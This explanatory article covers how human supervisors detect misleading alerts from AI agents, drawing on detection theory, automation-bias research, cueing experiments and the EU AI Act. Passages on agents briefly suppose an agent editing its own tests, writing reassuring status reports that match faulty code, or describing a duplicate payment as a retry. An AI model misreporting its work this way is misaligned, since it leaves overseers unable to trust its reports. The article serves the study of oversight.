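# How well human supervisors catch misleading alerts and automation errors when overseeing AI agents

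## What it means to supervise an AI agent by its alerts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by acting on software or equipment. Its supervisor is the person responsible for noticing its errors and stepping in. A supervisor with other work to do cannot follow every step, and so depends on alerts, which are signals that something may need attention, such as alarms, flags, failed checks and approval requests. Psychologists and engineers studied how people work with such signals long before AI agents existed, mostly in aircraft, process plants, cars and hospitals.

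A developer at an online shop might have a coding agent rewrite the code that pays refunds while she writes a report for a meeting that afternoon. A panel at the edge of her screen shows the agent's progress, with green ticks when automated tests pass and an occasional yellow warning. Every few minutes the agent stops for permission to run a command, and she clicks "approve" or "deny" and goes back to her report. Psychologists call this arrangement a dual task.

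A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it is bad enough to override the agent, and intervene by refusing a request, correcting the code or stopping the run. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, similarly describes oversight as a person monitoring an AI-supported task, usually while it runs, detecting errors and inadequate outputs, and intervening to keep the risks acceptably low. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that grew out of the same seminar, is more explicit about the judging step. It describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override it. The paper distinguishes error detection from handover, where a person takes over the task once the system has failed or reached its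 limits, and from the more demanding aim of a human and an AI system doing better together than either does alone.

Noticing, judging and intervening can fail separately. The developer may see a warning and misread it, or understand it correctly but find that the agent has already deployed the change. Langer and colleagues argue that for oversight to work, the overseer needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Alerts mainly affect her access to the facts. Better alerts will not help a supervisor who cannot stop the agent, or one who cares more about finishing early than about overseeing it.

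### Five ways a signal can mislead

A misleading alert is a signal that points the supervisor away from the truth. The developer could meet five sorts in one afternoon.

- *False alarm.* A warning appears that the agent is about to delete customer records. The command would only empty a scratch database that the agent made for testing.
- *False all-clear.* Every test passes, and yet the new code pays a refund twice if the customer double-clicks. Nobody had written a test for double-clicking.
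- *Wrong location.* A check fails in the file that prints receipts. That file is sound, and the fault lies three files away, in the currency conversion.
- *Wrong diagnosis.* An alert picks out the right step, the call to the payment company, and gives the cause as a slow network. In fact the agent has entered the wrong account number, and no amount of retrying will help.
- *Too late.* A notice comes up about an unusual volume of outgoing e-mail. By then four hundred customers have a message about refunds that the shop does not owe them.

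A false all-clear is unusual in that it may not appear on the screen at all. It can be a green tick, but often it is only the absence of a warning, which the developer takes to mean that nothing is wrong.

Anything that sorts cases into faulty and sound can be right in two ways and wrong in two:

| | There is a fault | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Miss | Correct rejection |

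In detection theory, researchers use counts like these to calculate a detector's sensitivity, its criterion (how much evidence it needs before it flags a fault) and the predictive value of its alerts. The predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have faults.

The table can score either the test suite or the developer, and their scores can differ. The double refund is a miss for the tests, but it is a hit for the developer if she tries the button herself and finds the bug. The table is also too coarse to capture some of the problems above. The failed check in the receipts file counts as a hit because there was a fault and something flagged it, even if she then spends an hour reading the wrong code. The e-mail notice, which was true but useless, also counts as a hit.

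### Acting wrongly, failing to act, and two habits behind both

A commission error is acting on a wrong alert or wrong advice, as when the developer believes the warning about customer records, stops the run and throws away an hour of sound work. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because no alert pointed to it, as when she accepts the code with the double refund in it. The second case is a little harder to classify if the code has green ticks, because a passed test can look like advice to accept the code or like the absence of an alarm. It makes more sense to count her acceptance as an omission error, since nothing in the tick points to the fault.

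Researchers also have terms for what people do before any error occurs. Compliance is responding when an alert sounds, and reliance is not checking while no alert sounds. A string of false alarms gives the developer a reason to comply less, while a long period in which no alert sounded and nothing was wrong gives her a reason, often a good one, to rely more.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated signal replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Either can lead a developer to accept the same bug, and some researchers regard them as overlapping forms of one phenomenon, but they go wrong at different points. Suppose an agent botches one job in ten, its current job handles money, and the developer does not open its changes all afternoon. She is being complacent, even if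 the code happens to be fine. If she instead opens the changes, doubts the line that sends the refund, and approves it because the tests passed, she is showing automation bias, since she let the test results outweigh what she saw in the code.

A missed fault does not prove that the supervisor was complacent. The error rate and the stakes rarely warrant checking every time, so a supervisor who checks exactly as often as they warrant will still miss some faults. Judging a supervisor complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked.

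### From radar watches to cockpits

Researchers have systematically studied how people watch for rare signals since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist working for the Royal Air Force, wanted to know why radar operators missed echoes late in a watch. He had people watch a plain clock face whose pointer moved in even steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

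Four decades later, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied that result to the control rooms of process plants. The paper, which remains a standard reference, describes designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

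Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but the operator will not notice that the alarm is not working if the automatic equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge allows that a rare event may call for "alarms on alarms", but adds that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse the operator.

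She thinks a more serious problem is that the operator must check the computer's work, even though the computer was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Where engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and using more factors than a person could, so nobody can verify them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve decisions that it was not good enough to make.

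Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and it takes time to build a picture of the plant's current state. She notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act on an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this.

The paper is an argument with no experiment of its own, and parts of it fit the developer badly. Mackworth's limit concerns people staring at a display where little happens, but she is writing, with her attention elsewhere. The refund system also can't be fully specified in advance. She knows what the shop owes its customers, while the agent has only a few lines of instruction. Checking can also take much less work than doing, since she can double-click the refund button and see what happens. The question about the alarm carries over almost unchanged. If the tests are her alarm, she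 needs some way to learn that they are not testing the right thing, and a long record of green ticks gives her less and less reason to look for one.

Automation bias got its name in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in highly automated cockpits. Aviation already used the word "complacency" for crews who didn't check a system because they assumed all was well. The new term covered a case that complacency did not, in which a pilot has the right instruments in view but follows the computer when it contradicts them.

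### What is different about an AI agent

Gaube and colleagues argue that today's AI systems need new forms of oversight. Their reasons include systems that act by themselves across many steps, outputs that are probabilistic and hard to explain, and performance that drifts over time. They use these reasons to justify a framework and do not measure how each one affects a supervisor. Some of the differences are easy to see in the refund job, though.

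The number of steps matters because an alert can come many steps after the error it relates to. If the agent misreads the refund policy at the third step, its approval request at the fortieth may still make sense given the steps in between. The developer then sees a reasonable command, and nothing in the request shows that the plan behind it is wrong.

AI agents also have no fixed list of failures. An engineer can put an alarm on a boiler because the safe range of pressure is known. Nobody can list beforehand all the ways an agent might get a refund system wrong, so the alerts cover only the failures somebody thought of. Industrial plants have the same problem to a lesser degree. Bainbridge observed that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility and that plants count on operators to fill the gaps.

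Unlike a gauge, which shows a number, an agent can attach a fluent paragraph of reasons to each request. The paragraph may help the developer by revealing an assumption she knows is false, or it may give her a plausible reason to click "approve". We cannot tell which effect is larger without testing.

Lastly, the agent may write its own status reports. The misreading that produced the wrong code can also produce a wrong summary that agrees with the code. A test suite that the agent cannot change gives the developer separate evidence. A closing message from the agent that all tests pass is much weaker evidence, particularly if the agent was free to edit the tests. Bainbridge described an older, related problem in which automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Besides hiding the symptoms, as that controller did, an agent can write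 a reassuring account of them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and it mentions automation bias by name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

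- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers noticing, judging and intervening fairly well, but it covers automation bias less fully. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency, but people who are aware of it can still be affected by it. The article doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors or require a test of whether they do. It requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible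 exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The duties are divided between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. Langer and colleagues note that Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The developer's case supports the point about context, because her employer set the afternoon deadline and a notice from the agent's provider would not change it.

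None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety legislation listed in Annex I. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

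The article will not apply to many agents. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists safety components in critical infrastructure, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among its high-risk examples. An agent that rewrites a shop's refund code would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks the shop's job applicants probably would. The lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar still considered it an open question how to oversee highly autonomous agents that are high-risk.

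### The kinds of evidence

Whether supervisors can do what the law expects of them is an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Detection theory makes it possible to calculate how often an alert will be right from its error rates and the base rate of faults, regardless of who is watching. Laboratory experiments can establish causes because they can vary one thing at a time, such as the share of cues that point to the right place, when an alert arrives, or the load of a second task. But the volunteers in them have nothing at stake and may see more faults in an hour than a working supervisor sees in a month. Experiments with current AI agents are closer to the developer's job, but their results may become outdated as quickly as the agents do.

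Workplace records show how people responded to real alerts over months or years, but a log of approvals seldom shows which requests should have been approved. Interviews and accident investigations can reconstruct what a person saw and believed. However, investigators take up cases because something went wrong, so those cases cannot show how often supervisors catch errors. Tests of warnings, interfaces and training are the most direct evidence on remedies, provided they count new false alarms and lost time as well as the extra faults caught.

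## What detection theory predicts about imperfect alerts

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on ambiguous evidence. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it. It applies to smoke detectors, radiologists and alerts on AI agents.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions while rewriting the refund system, and 20 of them are harmful, such as paying a customer twice or deleting a record that somebody needs. A monitoring program scores each action for how suspicious it looks and alerts the developer whenever the score passes a set level.

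### Why a good alert still makes mistakes

Harmful actions score higher on average, but a refund to the wrong account looks like any other refund, and deleting a scratch database looks alarming but does no harm. A graph of the scores would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for harmful actions further to the right than the one for sound actions. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with invented figures for eye pressure. Pressure ranges from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

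The criterion is the score at which the alert sounds. Lowering it catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones, because their score curves overlap. In a breast-screening illustration from Swets and colleagues, a lower criterion raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95% and the share of healthy women flagged from 20% to 50%. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires better evidence, so that the curves overlap less.

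Detection theory measures the quality of the evidence and the readiness to flag separately, with one number for each. Both numbers use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The second number, c, is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a detector that flags only on strong evidence and negative for one that flags on weak evidence. If the refund alert has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0.

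Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, consider this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology. In one of their examples, quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still tell good items from bad ones but have become less ready to call an item faulty. A remedy that corrects a shifted criterion will not help someone who can no longer see the faults. The falling hit rate in Mackworth's clock experiment could, in principle, have had either cause.

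### Most alerts are false when harm is rare

At these rates the alert catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions and also sounds for 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 alerts are true, so its predictive value is about 16%. The other 884 actions pass in silence, and 2 of them are harmful. If p is the base rate, then

predictive value = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

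Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about cars. Engineers could build collision warnings with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would precede a real one.

More of a detector's alarms are correct when faults are common. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave some volunteers in a simulated subway baggage search an aid with a d′ of 2.56, the same as the refund alert's, but put a forbidden item in 30% of the bags. Per 100 bags, the aid produced 27 true alarms and 7 false ones, a predictive value of 79%. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, had pharmacists check filled medicine bottles with an AI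 aid, and 24% of the bottles held the wrong drug. The aid advised rejection in 38 cases and was right in 22 of them, or 58%. If only 2% of the bottles had held the wrong drug, its advice to reject would have been right about 8% of the time. Experimenters have good reason to use so many faults, because at 2% a volunteer would see only two in a hundred trials. But the alarms their volunteers get are far more likely to be correct than the same equipment's alarms would be at work.

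The formula implies that an alert's predictive value falls as the agent becomes safer. Suppose the next version takes only 2 harmful actions in 1,000, and the alert stays the same. The developer now gets about 2 true alerts and 100 false ones, a predictive value below 2%. The alert is as sensitive as before, but it seems broken to someone who sees only the actions it flags.

Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such an alert. The refund alert classifies 900 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but an alert that never fired would classify 980 correctly.

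The developer's employer might respond to the false alerts by raising the criterion. If d′ stays at 2.56, a criterion that lowers the hit rate to 70% also lowers the false-alarm rate to about 2%.

| | Lower criterion (c = 0) | Higher criterion (c = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | about 2% |
| True alerts | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| Predictive value | about 16% | about 40% |
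| Silent actions | 884 | about 966 |
| Harmful actions among them | 2 | 6 |

The developer now gets 34 alerts instead of 116 and finds them much more worth reading. Three times as many harmful actions go unflagged.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether that is a good trade depends on what a check costs and what a harmful action costs. If a check always finds the harm, checking an action pays when

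probability of harm × loss from the harm > cost of the check.

With the lower criterion, a flagged action has an 18 in 116 chance of being harmful, so checking it is worthwhile if an overlooked harm would take more than about 6 times as long to fix as the check takes. An unflagged action has a 2 in 884 chance of being harmful, so the threshold rises to about 440 times. If a check takes the developer one minute, checking an unflagged action is worthwhile only if an overlooked harm would take more than seven hours to fix. When the fix would take between 6 and 440 times as long as the check, her best policy is to check every flagged action and no others.

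With the higher criterion, those limits fall to about 2.5 and 160. An alert is then worth checking at lower stakes than before, and so is a silence, because more harm goes unflagged. Imperfect checks raise the limits, and all four double if a check finds the harm only half the time.

This calculation gives a standard for judging whether a supervisor is complacent. If letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as having to make a check, a developer who uses the lower criterion and never opens an action that raised no alert will miss 2 harmful ones, but she will still have checked as often as she should. Some actions can do more harm than others, though, so she may be right to ignore an unflagged change to the wording of a receipt but wrong to ignore one to the line of code that sends the money. Researchers disagree about how closely real supervisors follow any such rule.

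The same reasoning shows where to put the criterion. Swets and colleagues explain that the best position depends on the base rate and on the benefits and costs of the four outcomes. The more common the fault and the more it matters to catch it, the lower the criterion should be. In symbols,

β\* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

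optimal c = ln(β\*) / d′

where β is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the sound curve at the criterion, β\* is its best value, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the developer checks every alert and nothing else. A false alarm then costs her one check, while a hit costs her one check and saves her the loss. The odds against harm are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1, so β\* is 49 × check / (loss − check). If the loss is 50 times the cost of a check, β\* is 1 and the best c is 0, which is the lower criterion in the table. The higher criterion is right for a loss of only about 8 times the cost.

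If a missed error loses a working day and a check takes a minute, a ratio of 480 to 1, the best c is about −0.9. The alert would then flag roughly a third of all sound actions, and about one alert in 18 would be right. A low predictive value therefore doesn't prove that the alert is badly designed. However, the developer would have some 360 alerts to check, which is six hours of work on an afternoon when she also has a report to write. The formula counts every check as the same one-minute loss and assumes that she looks at the 300th alert as carefully as the first.

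The developer could also deny every flagged request without checking it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives a rule for when to follow an alarm blindly, ignore it or check it, and credits the rule to the engineer Jessie Yang. In the simplest illustration, a correct response of either kind gains as much as an error of either kind loses, and a check uses up half that amount. A person should then ignore alarms with a predictive value below 25%, follow those above 75% blindly, and check the ones in between. These thresholds change with the values assigned to correct responses, errors and checks. About 84% of the developer's alerts concern sound actions, so checking an alert is better than denying it blindly if wrongly denying a sound action sets her back more than about 1.2 times as much as a check does.

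### Why false alarms and misses should do different damage

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), by the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer, reports an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to worthless ones to the end. After the experiment, Meyer suggested a distinction between compliance and reliance, which he developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). His example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot complies by acting when the light comes on, and relies on it by taking no precautions against ice while it is off.

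Compliance should depend on the predictive value of alerts, meaning the share that are true, and reliance should depend on the share of silent cases that are sound. False alarms lower the first share and so should reduce compliance, while misses lower the second and should reduce reliance. When the shop raises its criterion, the developer should take alerts more seriously, since about 40% of them are now true, and trust silence a little less.

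False alarms should have almost no effect on reliance. If the shop switched to a monitor that cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% and kept the hit rate at 90%, the chance that a silent action is harmful would fall from 1 in 442 to 1 in 481. By this standard, a developer who starts checking silent actions because of frequent false alarms is making a mistake, though an understandable one. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people keep their responses to alerts and to silence as separate as they should under the theory.

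People's responses to alerts do at least change in the directions the theory predicts. Schuler pooled published experiments in which volunteers had a second task. The volunteers followed alarms without checking more often when the alarms had a higher predictive value, and left silence unchecked more often when silence was more reliable. They were more likely to check an alarm than to follow it blindly when its predictive value was below around 70%, and the reverse was true above that. The 70% figure is a rough average over different tasks, because the analysis treats differences in workload and in the volunteers' ages as noise. On that evidence, a supervisor would more often check than blindly follow alerts that are right 16% of the time.

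The prediction about misses has a weak point, because misses can erode the developer's reliance only if she learns of them. She discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks it, but she may not hear about a double refund until the accounts department tells her weeks later, if ever. The rise from 2 harmful actions among 884 without alerts to 6 among 966 is also too small to notice in an afternoon. Her reliance may therefore stay the same even though the shop has made an action without an alert nearly three times as likely to be harmful.

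### The supervisor as a second detector

If the developer reviews only the actions the alert flags, she and the alert work as two detectors in series, and the agent has to stop only when the alert flags an action and she agrees. She can reject false alarms but cannot catch harmful actions that the alert missed. Suppose that she, like the alert, recognises 90% of harmful actions and wrongly condemns 10% of sound ones, and that her errors are independent of the alert's. She then blocks about 16 of the 18 harmful actions flagged and about 10 of the 98 sound ones, whereas the alert alone would have blocked all 98. But nearly 4 harmful actions get through, 2 that the alert missed and about 2 that she approved, compared with 2 for either detector alone.

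Individual radiologists have used a similar arrangement on their own. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that differences in criterion partly explained this. Radiologists then learned to examine all the images with a low criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

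All of this assumes that the developer's errors are independent of the alert's. In the worst case, she makes the same mistakes as the alert. She then confirms all 116 alerts and blocks the same 98 sound actions that the alert would have blocked alone, so her review changes nothing. Reviewing the actions that raised no alert would not help either, because she would miss both of the harmful ones, which she would probably have found if the errors were independent.

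The benefit of combining a developer's judgment with an alert shrinks quickly as their errors become more correlated. Suppose the developer examines every action, has the same sensitivity as the alert (d′ = 2.56), and combines her own impression with the alert's score optimally. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is d′ × √2, or 3.62. If their errors have a correlation r, it is d′ × √[2 / (1 + r)]. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the combined sensitivity to 2.96, which removes more than 60% of the gain.

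Developers who supervise AI agents have reason to expect their errors to correlate with the monitor's, because they read the agent's description of its action and the monitor may judge the action partly from the same description. If the agent writes that it is "retrying a failed refund" when the first refund went through, both will probably accept the second payment. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its impact and distorts the final estimate. A developer makes this error by treating a reassuring description and the lack of an alert as two separate reasons for confidence when the monitor raised no alert because of that description.

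There is little evidence on how much a person adds to an alarm. In Zhou's baggage-search experiment, screeners using a simple danger-or-safe alarm had a higher d′ than the alarm alone, by about 70% with the weakest alarm, 41% with the middle one and 11% with the best. This advantage would shrink somewhat even if the screeners' errors were independent of the alarm's, because a better alarm leaves less for a person to add. With a graded version of the best alarm, the screeners did worse than the alarm alone. Only six people worked at each level of alarm accuracy. Zhou also dropped one participant for being less accurate than the alarm, taking this as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions, which biases the comparison in favour of the screeners.

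Too many false alarms can also cancel the benefit of an alarm. According to a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, cited in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. This is in tension with the formula for the best criterion, which calls for many false alarms when harm is rare and severe.

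### Where an agent's work does not fit the theory

The refund example sets the number of harmful actions at 20, but a real shop would not know this number. To count the alert's misses, somebody has to check the actions that triggered no alert, which is the work the alert was supposed to save. Even a full audit would leave the true hit rate uncertain, because 18 hits out of 20 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. By the time the shop had audited enough actions to narrow this range, it might well have switched to a new version of the agent with a different base rate.

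The calculations also assume bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only under that assumption, that equal width is particularly doubtful, and that it cannot be tested with yes-or-no data. An agent's actions could easily violate the assumption. Suppose 14 of the 20 harmful actions are deletions, which the monitor recognises easily, and 6 are payments to the wrong account, which it cannot tell from correct payments. Lowering the criterion would then add false alarms but catch hardly any of the six wrong payments until the alert was flagging nearly every payment.

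Detection theory also treats the 1,000 actions as separate events. An agent that misreads the refund policy at its third step may take all 20 harmful actions as a result. If the alert had an independent 90% chance of catching each of them, the developer would almost certainly get a warning early on. But if the misreading makes every later action look reasonable, the alert may miss all 20. An alert with a 90% hit rate could catch nine in ten of the harmful actions that follow from any mistake, or it could catch every action from nine mistakes in ten and none from the tenth. The table of four outcomes also counts a hit on the first harmful action the same as a hit on the twentieth, although catching the first could prevent the other 19.

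Finally, someone has to decide what counts as faulty. This is easy for a double refund but much harder when an agent tidies up a colleague's code without being asked. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in the work of oversight, and note that people may have to monitor fairness between groups across many decisions. If the refund agent turns down claims from one part of town slightly more often than from another, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any single refusal. The pattern is still a fault, but the alert has no single action to flag, so the fault can't be counted as a hit or a miss.

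## Experiments on valid and misleading cues

In detection theory, the failed check in the receipts file is a hit, even though it directs the developer to the wrong place. Psychologists use cues to study where people look. Cues are signals that direct attention to a place, object or moment before the person has judged it, and their validity is the share that point to the right place.

### Posner's cueing task

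The psychologist Michael Posner developed the standard task in the late 1970s. A volunteer looks at a cross in the middle of a screen, with an empty box on each side. A cue appears, such as a central arrow or a sudden brightening of one box. A fraction of a second later, a small target appears in one of the boxes, and the volunteer presses a key as fast as possible. The exact interval between cue and target affects the result. The cue is valid if the target appears on the side it indicated and invalid if it appears on the other. A neutral cue, such as a plus sign, signals that a target is coming without indicating a side, much like an alert that a test has failed somewhere.

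Experimenters average her reaction times for each kind of cue and subtract:

benefit of a valid cue = neutral time − valid time

cost of an invalid cue = invalid time − neutral time

If a participant takes 300 milliseconds to respond after a neutral cue, 270 after a valid one and 340 after an invalid one, the valid cue speeds the response by 30 milliseconds and the invalid cue slows it by 40. An experiment without neutral cues would show only the 70-millisecond difference between valid and invalid cues, not how much each contributed.

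If v is the fraction of cues that are valid, a cue saves on average v × gain − (1 − v) × loss, where gain is the time a valid cue saves and loss is the time a misleading cue adds. It breaks even when v equals loss / (gain + loss), which is 57% here. When 80% of cues are valid, a cue saves an average of 16 milliseconds per trial. The formula treats the gain and loss as fixed, but people usually follow a cue more closely when it is right more often, which increases both.

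An invalid cue only delays Posner's volunteers, who almost always see the target eventually, but a developer who looks in the wrong file may never find the fault.

### Cues that capture attention and cues that need interpreting

A box that suddenly brightens at the edge of vision draws attention by itself. Psychologists call this exogenous attention. An arrow or a word in the middle of the screen works only if the viewer interprets it and then shifts her attention, which psychologists call endogenous attention. Another person's gaze is hard to classify. People attend to where a pictured face is looking even when the experimenter tells them to ignore the face, which suggests a reflex.

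Bobak and Langton (2015), in *Working memory load disrupts gaze-cued orienting of attention*, tested the effect of mental load by giving volunteers a second task. In the easy version, they recited the digits 1 to 9 in order, one per second, to a metronome. In the hard version, they said the digits in random order, which meant keeping track of what they had already said and suppressing familiar runs such as 1-2-3. Meanwhile, a face on the screen looked left or right, and 300 or 1,000 milliseconds later a star appeared on one side. The face looked toward the star's side only half the time, and the volunteers knew it.

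When the 24 volunteers were counting in order, they located the star in 369 milliseconds on the side the face was looking at and 379 on the other side. When they were producing random digits, they took 499 milliseconds on the side the face was looking at and 492 on the other, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 32 people identified a letter as T or F. Half saw the face, and the other half saw one of two boxes brighten.

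| Cue | Second task | Letter on cued side | Letter on other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Digits in order | 458 ms | 479 ms | 21 ms |
| Gaze | Random digits | 576 ms | 582 ms | 6 ms (could be chance) |
| Brightened box | Digits in order | 433 ms | 526 ms | 93 ms |
| Brightened box | Random digits | 541 ms | 613 ms | 72 ms |

The hard task removed the effect of gaze and left most of the effect of the box. The reductions were similar, though, at 15 milliseconds for gaze and 21 for the box. Bobak and Langton suggest that the box's brightening triggers both an automatic and a deliberate shift of attention, and that producing random digits disrupts only the deliberate one. No automatic effect remained for gaze. They used no neutral cue, so these differences can't be divided into how much valid cues sped up responses and how much misleading cues slowed them down.

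A flashing alert beside the failed file might therefore still catch the developer's eye while she is absorbed in her report, where a line of text naming the file would not. But a flash in the wrong place would catch her eye just as well, whereas a wrong text message could not mislead her if she hadn't taken it in. The experiment is weak evidence for any of this, because the volunteers were already watching the screen, the differences were under a tenth of a second, and a face differs from both an arrow and a line of text.

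The kind of second task probably matters too. Two earlier studies had people hold five digits in memory and found that this did not weaken the effect of gaze cues. Bobak and Langton argue that those volunteers could stop rehearsing the digits for the second or so that each trial took. Writing a report can also be paused, so the developer may keep more of her ability to use symbolic alerts than someone producing random digits. But producing random digits also slowed responses by more than 100 milliseconds overall, more than any misleading cue did.

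### Important targets that nobody cued

In applied studies of cueing, people search cluttered scenes for hard-to-spot targets. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2001 study by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens in which soldiers looked for enemy targets with the help of a cue that was right 85% of the time. Some soldiers saw the cue on a hand-held display, and others saw it in an augmented-reality headset, which lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. Compared with the hand-held cue, the headset cue helped more when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that was not a target.

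Yeh and Wickens also found that soldiers with the headset cue were worse at spotting other threats that had no cue, even high-priority ones. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, and it can happen even when the cue points to a real target. Suppose a test correctly flags a misaligned logo on the shop's receipts, but nothing flags the double refund in the next file. The developer may be less likely to find the double refund than if no alert had appeared. None of the five kinds of misleading alert covers this case, because the alert is true, correctly located and on time, and the harm comes from what it leaves out.

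Masha Maltz and David Shinar studied how the reliability of cues affects searches for hard-to-see targets in natural terrain. According to Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Maltz and Shinar found in 2003 that people relied more on reliable cues and so made wrong decisions on the occasions when those cues were wrong. False alarms were particularly harmful. Misleading cues did the most harm in difficult searches, where cues also helped most.

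More reliable cues can reduce total errors even when people are more likely to follow each wrong cue. Suppose a cue is wrong in 20 of 100 searches and the searcher accepts the wrong place in a quarter of those, making 5 errors. An improved cue is wrong in only 5 searches, but she now trusts it enough to accept the wrong place in 4 of them. Each wrong cue is more than three times as likely to mislead her, but total errors fall from 5 to 4. Whether real totals rise or fall depends on how fast trust grows with reliability. Warden and colleagues also cite a luggage-screening study as a possible exception to the rule that people fail more often when a more reliable aid goes wrong.

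### A highlight on the wrong bar of chocolate

Müller and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment that closely resembles the failed check in the receipts file. Volunteers inspected photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small defect such as a scratch or a hair. Before each photograph, they saw a message showing whether a simulated AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

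In 10% of trials, the verdict was right but the box surrounded a defect-free bar, and the real defect was elsewhere in the mould. Each of these trials had a matching trial in which a different volunteer saw the same verdict and a defect in the same place, but no box. Any consistent difference between the matched trials must therefore come from the box.

In the first experiment, which had 30 participants, the boxes cut the average response time across all trials from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds and the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%. The boxes helped when they surrounded the real defect, but misplaced boxes made errors more likely. Eye tracking showed that when a box was misplaced, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real defect less often, although individuals differed a great deal.

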